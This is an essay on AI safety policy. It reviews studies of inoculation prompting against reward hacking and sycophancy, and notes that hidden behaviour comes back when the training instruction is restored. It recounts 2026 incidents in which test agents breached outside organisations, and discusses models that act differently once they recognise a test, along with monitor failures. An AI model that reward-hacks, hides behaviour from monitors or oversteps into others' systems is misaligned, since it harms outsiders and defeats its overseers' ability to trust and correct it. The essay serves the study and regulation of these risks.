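Jose and Stastny tested this with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect checks, so it could get its reward by cheating, and trained it five times under each condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, except that those that learned with an inoculation instruction scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat.

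This is a fairly strong result, but Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment. The two teams used different training environments, so their results could differ for many reasons. In a third study, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026), strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models. The inoculation instruction also did better than a placebo instruction that didn't ask for the bad behaviour.

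The placebo matters because the model might tie what it learns to any fixed phrase in the training examples. Africa and Holmes (see below) report that Riché and Warncke attribute part of the technique's effect to this. The studies with placebos suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. If it were, "You always cheat" would work no better than a random sentence about the weather.

Inoculation may also have a drawback. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared several ways to stop reward hacking in a small model. All of them brought the rate below 20%, but penalising cheating preserved the model's honest performance better than inoculation did.

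The choice of outcome matters even more with flattery. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tested 16 instructions on a model that tended to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems. With the instruction in the better of two positions, agreement fell by 21 percentage points on average, but the model corrected the user's mistake in fewer than 0.6% of its responses. It mostly refused the task, gave no usable answer or kept the mistake while appearing to disagree. A regulator that measured only how often the model agreed with wrong answers could have wrongly concluded that the instructions worked.

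### Bad behaviour that comes back

The most serious doubt is whether inoculation removes a bad behaviour or just hides it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to identify itself as Hitler when a question came in a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time when asked its name. Most of the inoculated models almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the training instruction back. Some models also did it often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of their training instruction.

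The experiments were small, and models from the big developers may do better. When GPT-4.1 learned from answers it had written itself, as usually happens in reinforcement learning, putting the instruction back produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time instead of 21.6%. In another model, training on written reasoning along with the answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

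In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tried to solve the problem by replacing the English instruction with a new artificial word that users cannot type. In one experiment with bad advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction made 32% of answers misaligned after an ordinary form of inoculation, but only 0.1% after the new method. They concluded that the new method also hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they assumed an attacker had a copy of the model, an automated prompt search restored a good part of the behaviour in two of the three models.

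How a company releases a model affects whether the harm is reversible. If the company runs the model only on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when someone finds a trigger, which it can't do after publishing the model for anyone to download.

### What use in deployed models shows

Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that a company can use the technique and still produce a capable model, but not how much the technique contributed, because Anthropic also trained these models with many other safety measures. To find out, Anthropic would have to train a matching model without inoculation, which would be very expensive at full size.

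We also learn little from the absence of a known disaster. The public doesn't know the exact training instructions, and the triggers in the small experiments were hard to predict. Users might occasionally set one off and see only a strange answer. The developer's records could reveal a pattern, but only if someone looked for it.

### Who reported the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents from two developers got into other organisations' systems during tests. The public learned about these incidents in very different ways.

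OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably done it.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation the same day, and Redwood Research also reported on the case. METR evidently had access to detailed records, because it described the agents' reasoning and messages and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. That access is much better than relying on the company's summary, although OpenAI presumably still decided what METR could see.

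Anthropic took longer to make its first disclosure. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so at least one incident had gone unannounced for three months or more. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic then recreated the situations in simulations. The models again took harmful actions, but in every case only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic was rightly cautious about drawing conclusions about the real world from this. The simulations still had some value, because Claude Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on separate tests of the behaviours involved, such as recklessness.

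These incidents also complicate the condition that harm be limited, because the tests themselves put outsiders at risk, even though testing normally looks like the harmless part of AI development. A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped much if the developer hadn't noticed them, so developers would also have to search their records regularly and give an outsider enough access to check that they had searched properly.

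### The argument over evidence in AI policy

Scholars of AI policy broadly agree that governments should seek better evidence, but they differ more over what to emphasise while it is missing. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should follow evidence and help to produce it. They think policymakers should treat expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to speed up research. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, quotes them as saying that "policy should accelerate evidence generation". In a summary on the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they add that officials could help scientists form a consensus, including on what nobody yet knows.

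In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that people will use calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as defenders of tobacco did in the 1960s and defenders of fossil fuels did in the 1980s. Officials who must have strong proof before they act may neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study AI risks, and find that seven governments, including the EU, China and the United States, could do considerably more.

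The two groups could support many of the same rules, but the difference between them matters most when there is no evidence either way about whether a safety technique works. Suppose a developer releases a powerful model and relies on inoculation prompting to keep it safe. If officials say they can't restrict the model until someone proves that the technique fails, the developer benefits from the lack of evidence, as the makers of leaded petrol did in 1959.

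The comparison with tobacco isn't entirely fair to AI developers, because some of them publish unflattering results about their own models. But developers choose what to study and when to publish. Bommasani and colleagues' approach therefore needs a rule about who must produce the evidence and what happens if it isn't produced. Without one, the approach could easily lead to the delay that Casper and colleagues fear.

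### Rare disasters and near misses

Critics of toleration can object that this approach suits ordinary harms but not catastrophes. A doctor can learn from the first few patients who react badly to a treatment, but if the first serious failure of an AI safety technique kills thousands of people, regulators learn of the flaw too late to prevent those deaths. Years without a disaster are also very weak evidence that a technique works, just as years without a serious fire are very weak evidence that a nuclear plant is protected against one.

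Defenders reply that a disaster usually requires several failures, and people can count each one separately. Suppose a harmful act gets through only if training, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But if a single cause, such as a very convincing lie by the model, defeats all three, they could fail together as often as once in ten attempts.

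Distinguishing these cases requires counting how often the two failures happen together, not just how often each happens. In 1,000 attempts, training should fail about 100 times. If the monitor misses about ten of those 100, the two failures look independent. If it misses 60, they look correlated, and the developer has learned this without a disaster.

There are many near misses to count. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a document that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists several failures in the company's procedures. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, the company directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. To turn such reports into rates, regulators would also need to know how many agents ran and for how long, just as they need miles driven to interpret counts of car crashes.

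I think the reply succeeds for failures that get worse gradually, but not for every kind of failure. A more capable model might fail in a way that no earlier model could, or hide its failures from the people counting them. Near misses would then give no warning. Toleration is therefore a poor way to learn about a technique whose first failure could be catastrophic and irreversible. Officials would need to limit what the model can do or who can use it until they have other evidence.

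### What a time-limited toleration would specify

Most of these problems come from details that officials could settle at the start. For pre-release testing, they would need to specify at least the following:

- The developer records which version of the model it tested and keeps some tests the same from one version to the next.
- It reports how often the model recognised a test, using a measure that all developers share. Above an agreed rate, the test counts as having no result rather than as a pass.
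- A separate team hides faults in some models, and the developer reports what share of the faults its tests catch.
- The developer searches its records for harmful actions during tests and in real use, reports them within a fixed number of days and lets an outside reviewer inspect the records.

The terms for inoculation prompting would look different:

- The developer gives officials the exact instruction and says where in training it used it. Officials keep this confidential, because publishing the instruction could show users how to bring the behaviour back.
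- It trains smaller versions of the model with the instruction, with a placebo instruction and with neither, so that there is a comparison group.
- It measures misbehaviour without the instruction, with it and with similar and opposite instructions. It also measures whether the model still does its work correctly.
- It does not release the model for download while the toleration lasts.

Both permissions could expire after a year, or sooner if the developer releases a substantially different model. For inoculation prompting, a reasonable minimum for renewal is that inoculated models misbehave less than the comparison models under ordinary prompts, and no more than the comparison models under the prompts most likely to trigger a relapse. For testing, the regulator could require the tests to catch a minimum share of hidden faults, and set that minimum before anyone knows the developer's score.
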